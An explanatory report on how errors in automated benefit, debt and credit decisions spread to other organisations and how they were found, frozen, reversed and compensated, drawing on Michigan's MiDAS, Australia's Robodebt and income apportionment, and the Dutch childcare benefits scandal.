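# Repairing Automated Decisions After Other Systems Have Acted on Them

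## What happens when other systems act on a wrong decision

Public agencies and companies use software to decide who receives a benefit, who owes money and who may borrow, and they pass the results on to one another. A tax office takes income figures from employers, a benefits office takes them from the tax office, and a lender looks up a person's debts at a credit bureau, which collects and sells such information. When one of these decisions is wrong, the organisation that made it can correct its own entry, but other organisations may already have copied the entry and acted on it. Correcting the original does not undo what they did. Somebody has to find those later actions, stop the ones still running, and reverse the rest or pay compensation for them.

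The decisions at issue are consequential decisions, which materially affect a person's money, work, housing, credit, benefits, liberty or legal status. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) uses the same term for decisions about a person's access to education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by x.AI delays it. Colorado's definition is narrower than the one used here because it does not list liberty or legal status. It also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, although fraud detection produced one of the best-documented failures of this kind, in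 Michigan.

### An invented debt of 4,000 dollars

In an invented case, a woman claims unemployment benefit for ten weeks in spring and then finds a job in a warehouse. In October, the benefits agency's software compares her claim with her employer's wage reports, assigns her summer wages to the spring weeks, and records that she owes $4,000. Nobody checks the result, and the agency mails a notice to her old address.

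In November the agency orders her employer to deduct 200 dollars from each fortnightly wage. The payroll software makes six deductions before she changes jobs in January. In February the tax authority, which holds a list of debts owed to other agencies, withholds her refund of 900 dollars. The agency passes the remaining 1,900 dollars to a debt collector, who reports a default to a credit bureau in March. In April a lender's software reads the credit report and refuses her a car loan. She is now 2,100 dollars short and misses the rent, and the landlord charges a late fee. In June she finally reaches a caseworker, who sees the mistake and deletes the debt.

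The agency's database is accurate from that day, but the default is still on her credit report, the lender's refusal stands, and nobody has returned the $2,100.

Michigan went through much the same sequence on a large scale. Between 2013 and 2015, MiDAS, the automated system of the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of benefit fraud, with an error rate that reached 93 percent. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes the garnished wages (money that an employer must withhold for a creditor), seized tax refunds, repossessed cars, foreclosed homes and bankruptcies that followed. Some of the people accused were still failing credit checks in 2024, nine years after the agency had changed the system. Carr draws on press reports and legal scholarship and does not count how many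 people suffered each consequence.

### Copies, derived decisions and effects

The agency's entry of 4,000 dollars is the root record, the entry that first records a decision and supplies it to other systems. A downstream system is any system or organisation that receives the root record or something derived from it. The woman's problems in June fall into three layers.

Copies are the same entry held by downstream systems, such as the debt on the tax authority's list and in the collector's file. Derived decisions are new decisions that relied on the wrong entry. The tax authority decided to withhold a refund, the collector to report a default, and the lender to refuse a loan. Effects in the world are what these decisions did to her, such as the missing money, the late rent, the hours on the telephone, and perhaps an illness brought on by the strain. The landlord belongs to this last layer.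 He never saw the entry and knows only that the rent did not come, so no data correction will reach him.

A different remedy fits each layer. Rectification corrects an inaccurate stored entry. Reversal sets a decision aside so that it no longer has legal or practical effect. A compensating action is a later operation that cancels the effect of a completed one, such as a refund after a charge. The term comes from database engineering and does not refer to damages. Money compensation is payment for harm that neither rectification nor reversal can repair.

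| Layer | In the invented case | Remedy | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | The debt on the tax authority's list and in the collector's file | Rectification | Every holder of a copy |
| Derived decisions | Wage deductions, withheld refund, reported default, refused loan | Reversal | The body that made each decision |
| Effects in the world | 2,100 dollars gone, late fee, lost time, illness | Compensating action for the money taken, money compensation for the rest | The body that took or received the money, often under a court's order |

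The layers can also repeat. Once the credit bureau has stored the default, its entry is a root record for every lender that buys a report. The collector is now a furnisher, which is a lender or other body that supplies information about people to a credit bureau.

In the bottom row, refunds are much easier to obtain than compensation for further harm. The American Law Institute's *Restitution 3d § 18 Permits Recovery* (2016) reports a California bankruptcy case in which the court ordered the return of garnished funds after the judgment behind the garnishment was reversed. In Michigan, MiDAS marked a man named Vela as a fraud, and the state claimed more than 25,000 dollars from him. An administrative law judge found that the state had wrongfully garnished over 4,800 dollars of his wages, and he had the money back a little over a month later, according to Michigan Public (2017), the state's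 public radio network. He had worked twelve-hour days to get by in the meantime. The state repaid what it had taken from people like him but fought against paying anything further, according to Michigan Public (2022).

The class action over MiDAS's false fraud accusations lasted seven years before the parties settled for 20 million dollars. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) presented that sum as fair compensation for people's suffering. A court approved the settlement in January 2024. Carr writes that it covered about 3,000 people, fewer than one in ten of those MiDAS had wrongly accused. Some of the people covered had lost houses, and an even split would give each person less than 7,000 dollars.

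### Why deleting the root record is not enough

Data exports mostly run one way. The US Social Security Administration posted 5.6 million deaths to its register in 2025 and determined that 12,504 of them were wrong, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026). The agency shares its death file with other federal bodies and with outside users. These users include banks and credit bureaus, and errors can lead to closed accounts and refused credit or employment, according to the Social Security Advisory Board. When the agency finds an error, it removes the death from its register, which also removes it from the shared file, and updates its own payment records. It then gives the living person a letter to explain the mistake to creditors, mortgage companies and doctors. A bank that closed an account because of the old file may therefore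 learn of the error from its customer.

An agency that wanted to notify every organization that had used a wrong decision would often not know which ones had. The benefits agency in the invented example knows that it sent the debt to the tax authority and the collector, but it has no reason to know which credit bureau the collector reports to, let alone which lenders bought a report between March and June.

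Even a complete list would not be enough, because the derived decisions belong to other bodies, each with its own powers and deadlines for appeal. Dutch officials speak of chains, in which one agency's automated decision is an input to the next agency's decision. In *Automated Administrative Chain Decisions & Legal Protection*, van Eck (2019) studied two such chains, one for child benefit and one for income tax. A parent who is refused child benefit by one agency also fails to get a supplement from another, because the supplement depends on the benefit. If a court later quashes the refusal, the law treats it as never having existed, but van Eck found that some of its effects could survive in practice. The next agency hesitated to reopen old decisions because it feared that doing so might disrupt its computer systems, and the agency at the start of the chain regarded the later consequences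 as outside its competence. Her fieldwork covered two organisations, so it explains how this happens but not how often.

The body that holds the money may also have no say over the debt. In the United States, the Treasury diverts tax refunds to pay debts owed to other federal agencies and to states. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Bureau of the Fiscal Service (BFS) Offsets for Non-Tax Debts* explains this procedure to taxpayers. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service tells callers that the creditor agency makes all decisions about the debt, refunds and removal from the programme, so anyone who disputes a debt has to go to that agency.

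Courts have had to decide whether a later decision stands when the one it relied on proves unlawful. In a South African case about a housing development approved over Muslim graves, Howie and Nugent (2004), in *Oudekraal Estates (Pty) Limited v The City of Cape Town*, held that the approval had been invalid from the outset but had legal consequences until a court set it aside. They reasoned that a modern state could hardly function if everyone were free to ignore official acts they believed to be invalid. They relied on the legal scholar Christopher Forsyth, whose "second actor" theory makes the validity of the later decision depend on the later decider's own legal powers. For example, if a statute lets the tax authority withhold refunds for any debt that another agency has certified, the withholding may be lawful even though the debt never existed, but it is unlawful if the statute requires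 an actual debt. Heywood, in *Second actor theory*, recommends this approach to Australian courts and accepts that they may consider the chaos of unravelling later decisions when they interpret the statute. This concession is practical, but it favours errors that have spread widely over errors caught early.

Steven Romet, a Dutch motorist, reported his driving licence stolen in November 1995. Over the next sixteen months, the vehicle registration agency entered 1,737 vehicles in his name, apparently after others presented the stolen licence. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Romet v. the Netherlands* (2012), other authorities then taxed him, fined him, detained him over unpaid fines, and stopped his welfare benefits on the grounds that a man with so many vehicles could not be poor. In 2004 the agency cancelled the 240 registrations still in his name, but only from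 that date onwards. It left the earlier record uncorrected because, it argued, retroactive cancellation could affect the legality of decisions that prosecutors and the tax administration had based on the register.

The Dutch courts agreed with the agency, and the first court also faulted Romet for letting more than seven years pass. The European Court found a violation of his right to private life, on the narrow ground that the authorities should have invalidated the licence as soon as he reported it missing. It awarded him 9,000 euros for non-financial harm but rejected his claim for 83,701.86 euros in lost benefits because he had submitted no supporting documents.

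Finally, people who relied on a decision in good faith may have a right to keep what they gained. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 2329.45* (2016) covers land sold to satisfy a judgment that an appeal court later reverses. The buyer keeps the land, and the creditor who won the original judgment must instead pay the former owner the sale price with interest. A former owner whose house sold for less than it was worth receives only the sale price and interest. The rule protects buyers who could not have known that the judgment would be reversed, and without it few people would bid at such sales.

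### Contesting, freezing and tracing a decision

None of these remedies starts by itself. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge it, and have it changed by someone with the power to do so. Philosophers have mostly focused on the information this requires. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing enough information for a person to demand that a decision be revoked, and they observe that the affected person has to detect the error. They doubt that counterfactual explanations, the usual kind, are adequate for this. Such an explanation describes what change in the data would have changed the outcome, but it is a poor way to discover that the data were wrong. The lender in the invented case could truthfully tell the woman that it would have approved her loan if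 not for the default, and she would still not know that a computer had put her summer wages in the wrong weeks. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) therefore argues for access to evidence, including the values that the system actually used about the person, and a chance to supply further information.

Reviewers can do little with information unless they also have the authority to act on it. Under a law passed by the Colorado General Assembly, a person who receives an adverse outcome may ask for review by someone who can override the decision, considers the primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. The organisation has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law also provides for correcting inaccurate personal data, but it does not require anyone to correct opinions, predictions or scores. A lender might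 therefore have to correct a false record of a default but could leave unchanged the risk score it had calculated from that record.

Deductions continue while a doubtful decision is being checked unless someone imposes a freeze, a temporary halt to any action based on that decision. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency Reaches Agreement in Suit Over Computer Determined Fraud Cases* (2017) describes a freeze in which the agency agreed to keep delaying collection while an appeal was pending. This helps only people who know they can appeal, so it would not have helped the woman whose notice went to an old address.

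A provenance record is a stored account of which data, rule and system produced a decision, and who received it. Carr reports that when lawyers challenged the MiDAS accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them. Poor records also make it harder to correct errors that an agency readily admits. The SSA Office of the Inspector General examined a random sample of 175 living people with false death entries and found that in 78 cases staff had corrected the entry without properly documenting why it had been there or why they removed it, so the agency cannot identify the root causes and prevent more false entries. Colorado's new law requires organisations to keep records for three years and lists software versions and change logs as examples. Its record-keeping clause does not require them to record who received a decision, which is the part of a provenance record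 that downstream repair depends on most.

### Four questions for every case

The cases range from Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts, to disputes over American credit reports and errors by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, for example sending payments or editing records. Four questions allow a comparison between them:

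1. Could anyone find the wrong decisions?
2. Could anyone stop their effects?
3. Did the correction reach every recipient?
4. Who carried the burden?

The search in the first question must include people who never complained, because an agency that waits for appeals will find only the errors that somebody noticed. It must also include derived decisions, which are held in other organisations' files. Delivering a corrected entry only partly answers the third question if the recipient leaves its own decision unchanged.

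Widlak and Peeters (2020), in *Administrative errors and the burden of correction and consequence*, distinguish two burdens that citizens bear when government bodies share faulty data: the effort of getting the error corrected, and the consequences of the error itself, such as the loss of a benefit or service. Their example is a Dutch woman whose troubles began with a police registration error about her stolen car. The woman with the invented debt bears both burdens. She has to write to the tax authority, the collector, the credit bureau and the lender, each time with proof that the agency has deleted the debt, and until they answer she is still 2,100 dollars short.

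## Robodebt: finding, freezing and refunding unlawful welfare debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's federal government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Its central error, like the one in the invented case, was to assign people's wages to weeks in which they had not earned them. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the federal judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at no less than 1.763 billion Australian dollars, raised against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about 751 million dollars from about 381,000 of them. It deducted money from their later benefits, took their tax refunds and recovered money from their bank accounts.

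A single agency, now called Services Australia, raised, collected and later cancelled these debts, so it could reverse most of the damage without persuading other organisations to reopen their decisions. The repair was still slow because the agency could not tell unlawful debts from lawful ones or stop collecting one kind without stopping the other.

### How averaging created a debt

Australian law bases a person's benefit for each fortnight on their income in that fortnight, but the tax office records income by the year. A mismatch between the income a person reported for their benefit and the tax office's figure may mean that they under-reported their wages. According to *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, staff checked about 20,000 of the riskiest mismatches a year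 before Robodebt began. They asked the person or the employer for pay records, and only as a last resort did they divide the annual figure evenly among the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

From 2015, the agency set out to review every mismatch since the 2010–11 tax year. It mostly stopped asking employers about mismatches and left people to explain them, through an online system from 2016. If people did not answer, or answered only in part, the agency filled the gaps with averages and raised a debt.

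In a much simplified example, suppose a benefit pays 600 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200 dollars in that fortnight. A man without work claims it for the 13 fortnights from July to December and receives 7,800 dollars. In January he stops claiming and starts a job that pays 2,000 dollars a fortnight, and by the end of June he has earned 26,000 dollars. He received what the rule allows, so he owes nothing.

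Averaging divides the 26,000 dollars by 26 fortnights and assigns him 1,000 dollars in each, including the 13 in which he earned nothing. An income of 1,000 dollars reduces the benefit by half of 800, or 400 dollars, so he should apparently have received 200 dollars a fortnight instead of 600, which creates a debt of 13 × 400 = 5,200 dollars. That debt would be correct for someone who had earned 1,000 dollars in each of those fortnights. Averaging produces errors when work is casual, seasonal or interrupted, which is often why a person claims a benefit for only part of a year.

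Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the legislation. According to Beach, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then heard appeals against federal decisions, rejected the method in numerous cases. The government kept using it, and each successful appeal cancelled only that person's debt.

The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for new debts on 19 November 2019. Eight days later, in *Amato v The Commonwealth of Australia*, the Federal Court declared, with the consent of both sides, that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that Ms Amato owed a debt. On 29 May 2020 the government announced that it would refund all repayments on debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

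### Finding the averaged debts

The agency began looking for these debts in November 2019. Its computer system could not list them because it had no marker to show whether a debt was based on averaged tax data, payslips or both, so staff had to open the files one by one. Manthorpe described the five categories staff used to sort them.

| Category | Basis of the debt | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A | Averaging alone | Frozen once sorted, later refunded |
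| B | Averaging in part | Frozen once sorted, later refunded in full |
| C | Other evidence in the end, such as payslips or bank statements | No refund |
| D | Averaging, but with "clear evidence" that the person had agreed to the figures | Not frozen, refundable from May 2020 |
| Z | Outside the scheme | No refund |

The agency gave priority to the debts most likely to involve averaging, which it identified by looking for identical earnings in consecutive fortnights. Dividing an annual income evenly produces the same amount every fortnight, whereas a casual worker's real earnings vary. Debts with at least 90 percent consecutive identical earnings went into the first priority group, those with between 1 and 89 percent into the second, and those with none into the third. A steady salary also produces identical earnings, so the agency used the pattern only to set the order of review, and staff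 still had to compare each record with the tax data and the notes on file.

In February 2020 the agency widened the search to include debts from the scheme's first year, when staff had applied the new approach by hand before the online system opened, and debts that the first search had left out because of technical limits. This added more than 97,000 averaged debts. The government put the number of averaged debts at 470,000 in May 2020, and by August the count had reached 525,648, about 70 percent of all debts raised under the scheme. The August count excludes debts that the agency had already cancelled or fully waived.

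Some files contained too little information to show how the debt was calculated. Staff could refer these files to a helpdesk, but the agency did not tell Manthorpe how the helpdesk would decide them. Staff also did not have to record the evidence they used to choose a category, so the clean-up repeated the record-keeping fault that had made it necessary. A person who later disputed the result would find the category on file but not the reasons for it.

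Checkers reviewed 45,000 of the sorting decisions. In June 2020 the agency estimated that it might have missed between 2,000 and 6,000 averaged debts, at most about 1 percent of the total, though it is unclear how it arrived at these figures. By October it had found 113 missed debts. Staff had wrongly classed 102 of these as not averaged, and the other 11 had never entered the search. The accounting firm KPMG, which the agency had hired to check the process, called it reasonable given the poor data, but also recorded that the agency accepted a high remaining risk of missing debts.

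People whom the search had missed could ask about their debt through an online tool, but the agency had told the public that they didn't need to get in touch because it would contact them if necessary. Manthorpe feared that people whom staff had wrongly classed as ineligible would keep waiting for a letter that the agency was not going to send. He recommended that the agency write to everyone with a debt under the scheme whom it had not found eligible. The agency accepted this and sent many of the letters as part of a class action settlement.

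The agency had also used averaging before Robodebt, since the early 1980s. In small samples of its income checks, it found that 17 percent of those from 2009 and 24 percent of those from 2011 had led to debts that involved averaging. The refund decision covered only debts raised from 1 July 2015. For older debts, the agency agreed to cancel any part that was based only on averaging, but only if the person asked for a review.

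### Why the agency could not freeze one kind of debt

Collection continued on every debt under the scheme until staff had classed it as based on averaged income. The agency said its staff had assessed 96 percent of the debts by the end of February 2020, so some people kept paying for three months or longer after the government abandoned income averaging.

The agency told Manthorpe that it could not freeze all the scheme's debts at once, because its software did not assign repayments to particular debts. When a person had several debts, the software distributed each repayment among them according to an internal ranking. A bulk freeze would have stopped the collection of unrelated, lawful debts too. The agency also feared that people would be confused if it paused and then resumed collecting valid debts.

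Manthorpe accepted that staff probably could not have sorted the files faster, but thought the agency should have paused all debts first. Temporarily halting collection of a valid debt does far less harm than continuing to collect an unlawful one, and letters could have explained the interruption. The agency already paused debts in areas hit by natural disasters. On 3 April 2020 it began a national pause because of the pandemic, less than five months after it had ruled out a bulk freeze for Robodebt. A general pause was therefore feasible, though it would have delayed the collection of some valid debts. He added that an agency that wants to pause only some debts should build its systems to make that possible.

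Freezing debts one at a time did not work reliably either. Manthorpe's report reprints his September 2020 submission to a Senate committee, which described a person with two debts, one calculated by income averaging and one not. The agency froze the averaged debt and kept withholding part of the person's benefit to pay off the other. When the other debt reached zero, the software applied the rest of the withheld money to the frozen debt instead of returning it.

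Other payments continued because people had set them up themselves. In September 2020 the agency identified 5,833 people who were still paying towards averaged debts by direct debit, credit card or bill payment. It could not cancel an arrangement between a customer and a bank, and it usually contacted such people only after they had begun to overpay. It eventually sped up their refunds. Of the 5,664 people who did not need individual help, 5,574 had received refunds by November 2020, 36 had stopped paying, and 54 had neither received a refund nor stopped paying.

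People in category D kept paying because the agency treated their debts as agreed. But someone who confirms the tax office's annual income figure may not realise that the agency will spread it over the whole year. The agency had also warned people that they might have to pay back more if they did not cooperate. Manthorpe considered such agreements too doubtful to justify further collection.

A freeze also left the debt on the person's record, where it could still affect other decisions. Benefit recipients can ask for an advance, a lump sum for irregular expenses such as school uniforms. The law bars advances to anyone who owes a debt recoverable from their benefit, and the agency took this to include frozen debts. One person with a job offer repeatedly asked for an advance to buy petrol for the journey to work, and staff refused each time because of a debt that turned out to have been calculated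 by averaging income.

The agency suggested that such people could repay the debt in full, see a social worker or request an urgent payment, which is available only in exceptional and unforeseen circumstances. Manthorpe did not consider these adequate substitutes. The agency then prioritised refunds for people who needed an advance. By November 2020 it had traced everyone it had refused an advance in the previous year and cleared their averaged debts. This removed the obstacle to new applications, but too late to help with urgent expenses.

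Many people did not know about the clean-up. The agency posted a short message on its website but wrote to nobody directly about it for six months after the November 2019 announcement, citing the need for care during the class action. One person only learned that their debt was frozen after contacting the agency about a request for a review.

The end of averaging even stopped some people from challenging their debts. Reviewers who could find no pay records could no longer use averages instead, and were instructed to put the informal review on hold. A person needs a formal internal review before appealing to the tribunal, so those whose informal reviews were on hold could not appeal. The agency agreed to decide such cases on whatever other evidence it had.

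### Refunds for current and former customers

The agency set aside each averaged debt on the ground that it was not lawfully recoverable, and decided instead that nothing was payable. It then refunded all repayments, plus any interest and recovery fees it had charged. People whose debts were only partly based on averaging also received full refunds. This forgave some genuine overpayments, but it meant the agency did not have to recalculate half a million debts.

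After a debt was reversed, the agency could still raise a new one for the same period based on payslips or bank statements. Manthorpe asked the agency either to say publicly that it would not raise such debts or to warn people that it might. The agency "noted" both recommendations without accepting them.

Current customers did not have to do anything to get their refunds, because the agency already paid benefits into their bank accounts. It wrote to them in July 2020 and sent the refunds two to four weeks later. The agency often had outdated addresses and bank details for former customers, so it asked them to confirm their details online and paid them within five business days after they did. It sent reminders by letter and text message, also phoned them, and set no deadline. Its payment system could pay one person at most $6,999 a day, so larger refunds arrived in instalments.

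By 3 September 2020 Services Australia had cleared the debts of about 356,570 people and refunded about 620 million dollars. Its *Robodebt refunds*, last updated in January 2025, states that a very small number of former customers are still owed money because the agency has no current contact or bank details for them. The agency does not use refunds to pay off a person's other welfare debts unless the person asks.

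At first, people who had appealed early and lost could not get the refunds that people who had never complained received automatically. Staff instructions from August 2020 ruled out a refund if the tribunal had upheld an averaged debt before November 2019, because the agency had no power to change a tribunal's decision. About 1,400 people had taken some 2,000 averaged debts to the tribunal, though it had not upheld all of them.

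Manthorpe argued that nobody should be worse off for having appealed, since the tribunal had decided these cases without knowing that the government would abandon averaging. The agency changed its instructions so that a specialist team would look at each case. In February 2021 it accepted his recommendation to find a solution but cautioned that refunds would depend on legal authority. The matter was still unresolved when his report was published that April. The agency's later refund page does not list tribunal decisions among the reasons for refusing a refund, but that does not show that all these people were paid.

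About 240,000 reviews were unfinished in November 2019, and the agency had not yet decided whether the people under review owed anything. It had already told them that it might average their income if they did not supply payslips, and Manthorpe worried that this warning would continue to influence what they sent in. The agency agreed to correct the earlier letters for every review it continued.

### Two settlements

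Refunds did not cover the other losses the debts had caused. A class action over those losses, in which a few named people sued on behalf of many, began in November 2019. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of about $112 million for people from whom the government had collected money on averaged debts.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on Robodebt in July 2023 and published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. The documents supported a more serious accusation, misfeasance in public office. This requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were, and that they knew or did not care that they would probably harm someone. In September 2024 two members of the class asked for permission to appeal against the old settlement, arguing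 that no judge would have approved it with this evidence. The government agreed to a new settlement after mediation in July 2025, before the appeal was heard.

Beach set the 2021 orders aside with both sides' consent and approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. He thought the misfeasance case grew stronger from 2017, when the scheme's problems were well known, but no court has ruled on it because the parties settled. The government will pay up to 475 million dollars in compensation, 13.5 million for legal costs and up to 60 million to administer the payments. It will not reclaim the earlier 112 million. A company that financed the appeal will receive 35 million of the compensation, which leaves about 440 million for the class, plus interest. Anything unspent goes back to the government.

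Most members can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The amount and the proof required depend on what happened to their debt.

| Position of the group member | Fixed payment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged debt, some or all of it collected | 1,750 dollars | None |
| Averaged debt, later recalculated at less than the agency had collected | 1,750 dollars | None |
| Averaged debt, later recalculated at no less than the agency had collected | 1,000 dollars | Proof of some loss |
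| Averaged debt, nothing collected | 1,000 dollars | Proof of some loss |
| Debt based on income details that the person supplied in reply to a Robodebt letter | None | Not eligible |
| Close to a group member who died | None | Individual assessment only |

An individual assessment can pay far more, but the person has to document the loss. It covers further financial loss, interest, and aggravated damages, which have no upper limit. Compensation is capped at 50,000 dollars for a recognised psychiatric illness and at 20,000 for other non-financial harm. If the claims exceed the fund, everyone who chose assessment receives proportionally less, although the evidence before the court suggested that the fund would cover nearly all the claims. One objector pointed out that people in severe hardship had often been unable to see a doctor or keep records at the time, and now had to prove what they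 had suffered.

Relatives and others close to a person who died were not part of the original lawsuit. They can now claim if the debt contributed materially to the death and they suffered a recognised psychiatric illness as a result. Beach admitted this group because of the many documented deaths connected with Robodebt.

Unlike the 2021 settlement, this one required people to register. About 116,000 had done so by the time of the judgment. Even if all of them had averaged debts, they would make up little more than a quarter of the 433,000 people against whom the government raised such debts. An objector had warned that vulnerable people would not realise they needed to register this time. Given these figures, the concern seems justified, although some people may have decided that the payment was not worth the trouble.

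The judgment projected that all fixed payments would go out by February 2027 and all individually assessed ones by the end of July 2028. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated on 21 October 2026, gives slightly later dates, with fixed payments going out between October 2026 and March 2027 and individually assessed ones expected to begin only in mid-2028. Someone whose debt dates from 2016 may wait twelve years for compensation.

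### Income apportionment, a second unlawful method

People who answered a Robodebt letter with payslips did not have their income averaged, so they received neither a refund nor a share of the settlement. Many of their debts were probably still unlawful. Klapdor writes in *Miscalculation*, a briefing from Australia's Parliamentary Library, that the scheme's debts based on payslips and similar evidence are likely to have involved income apportionment, a separate method that the agency used until December 2020.

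Robodebt spread a year's income over the whole year, while income apportionment spread the income on a single payslip over the days of its pay period. Apportionment was a problem only when the pay period straddled two benefit fortnights. The Department of Social Services' guide for decision-makers, *Validation of the historical use of income apportionment*, gives the example of Duncan, a student in 1998 whose payslip showed 700 dollars for two weeks at a café but not the days he had worked. The agency assumed he earned 50 dollars a day. Twelve of the days fell in one benefit fortnight and two in the next, so it counted 600 dollars in the first and 100 dollars in the second. If Duncan had worked only in the first twelve days, the correct figures would have been 700 dollars and zero.

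The law required the agency to count income in the fortnight in which a person first earned or received it. A 2003 provision allowed the agency to spread income within a fortnight, and staff mistakenly believed it also allowed them to spread income across two fortnights. Individual errors were usually much smaller than under Robodebt. In Klapdor's example, apportioning income this way lowers a person's benefit over two fortnights from $526.50 to $463.80 and creates a debt of $62.70.

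The number of debts, however, was about ten times as large. The department first estimated that the practice could affect 5.3 million debts, then raised the estimate to 5.5 million, involving around 3 million people and worth 4.4 billion dollars. The Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee reported that about 63 percent of the employment-income debts in a sample had relied on apportionment. In about 35 to 40 percent of the sampled cases, the mistake had made the debt slightly lower than a lawful calculation would have.

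The agencies learned of the problem in October 2020 but did not pause recovery of the debts until October 2023. By November 2024 the pause covered more than 100,000 people. In *Accountability in Action*, Anderson (2023), the next Commonwealth Ombudsman, criticised the agencies for having no plan to put things right after three years. He suggested cancelling the debts on a large scale instead of recalculating them. He wrote that the agencies would also have to give people clear information about other remedies, because cancelling a debt does not help those who have already paid it or who received too little benefit.

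### Validating the old calculations

The government changed the law retrospectively. The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* provides that no past decision is invalid merely because the agency apportioned income earned between 1 July 1991 and 6 December 2020. It excludes each version of Robodebt by name, so that scheme's debts based on averaged income remain unlawful.

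The Act also covers decisions that were based on other decisions. If apportionment led the agency to find that someone had not qualified for a benefit, and that finding created a debt for family payments, both debts now stand. Robodebt staff had spent months identifying the debts affected by a bad method. A statute can settle the status of all such decisions without anyone having to identify them, but this one did so by upholding the debts.

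People keep any claim under the general law (law made by judges rather than Parliament) that they had before the Act. They can bring it in the Federal Court as if the Act did not exist, unless they accept money from the scheme that the Act set up alongside the validation.

Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* sets out payments based on the size of the debt. People receive the full amount of a debt under 200 dollars, 200 dollars for a debt of 200 to 1,999 dollars, 400 for one of 2,000 to 4,999, and 600 for anything larger. The average potentially affected debt is about 800 dollars, for which a person would receive 200. Only people who apply are paid, and applications close on 29 January 2027. Relief can also be automatic. On 20 March 2026, the same Act wiped out amounts under 250 dollars that the agency had recorded but not yet raised as debts.

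The payments cover a shorter period than the validation. The scheme begins with debt periods from 20 September 2003, so someone with an apportioned debt from 1998, the year in Duncan's example, has a valid debt again but cannot apply for a payment. Someone the agency underpaid has no debt, so they cannot claim under the scheme either.

The case for validation rests mainly on how old and poorly documented the debts are. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025) sets out the government's reasoning: the average debt is 19 years old, people have fully repaid about 97 percent of them, and only a manual check can show whether apportionment affected a particular debt. Recalculation would occupy thousands of officials for many years and reopen matters that most people consider closed. Klapdor reports that staff could recalculate only a small proportion of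 the cases the agency sampled, which supports this reasoning. Recalculation would also have shown some people that they owed more.

These are good reasons not to recalculate, but they weigh less against cancelling unpaid debts or paying people automatically, because neither requires old payslips. The government objected that a general waiver would be unfair to people who have to repay debts unaffected by apportionment. Anderson (2025), in *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No.2) Bill 2025*, replied that the two groups differ because an agency acted unlawfully towards only one. He also doubted that twelve months would be long enough to reach everyone, and more than half of the potentially affected debts belong to people who no longer receive payments from the agency. The Office of Impact Analysis, which grades such proposals, rated the government's analysis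 "adequate" and would have liked more detailed cost and benefit figures.

Validation is hardest to defend for people convicted of benefit fraud. The prosecution may have relied on an apportioned amount, and in November 2023 two people convicted in such cases were still serving custodial sentences. Services Australia excludes anyone found guilty of fraud from payments for the debt concerned, reasoning that a wrong amount does not disprove intent to deceive. People in this position can appeal against their conviction or sentence and ask the agency to recalculate the debt for the appeal.

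Anderson acknowledged that most of the sampled debts would still have existed under a lawful calculation, though often for a different amount. But a prosecutor must prove every material fact beyond reasonable doubt, and some people may have convictions for taking money they never received. He criticised the bill for not directly addressing their position. The government has contacted some of those affected, but they must find a lawyer and bring the appeal themselves.

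## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: clearing the debts that followed

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly stopped or reclaimed childcare benefit from tens of thousands of parents, many of whom it treated as fraudsters. The demands often ran to tens of thousands of euros, and parents borrowed to pay them or fell behind with the rent. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

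Australia refunded the money it had collected under Robodebt but did not take on people's debts to landlords and banks. The Dutch government tried to clear debts of that kind as well.

### How parents came to owe the money

From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model selected files but did not decide that a parent owed money. Many victims instead came under suspicion because they used a childminding agency that a fraud team was investigating.

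A strict reading of the law made the debts large. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs, and those who could not prove they had paid their full share lost the benefit for the entire year. Failing to prove payment of a few hundred euros could therefore leave a parent with a debt of more than 10,000 euros. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading until October 2019.

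Officials' handling of the files made matters worse. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge of the recovery, lists five signs that officials were biased against a parent. They include stopping the benefit without looking at the individual case, demanding far too many documents, and refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found unlawful discrimination in 28 of the 31 complaints from parents that it decided.

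### The fraud register

Until February 2020 the tax authority also kept a register of suspected fraud, known by its Dutch initials FSV, with entries on more than 270,000 people. Some were listed because of an unverified tip, and an entry could lead to a person being denied a payment plan. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority 3.7 million euros over the register in 2022.

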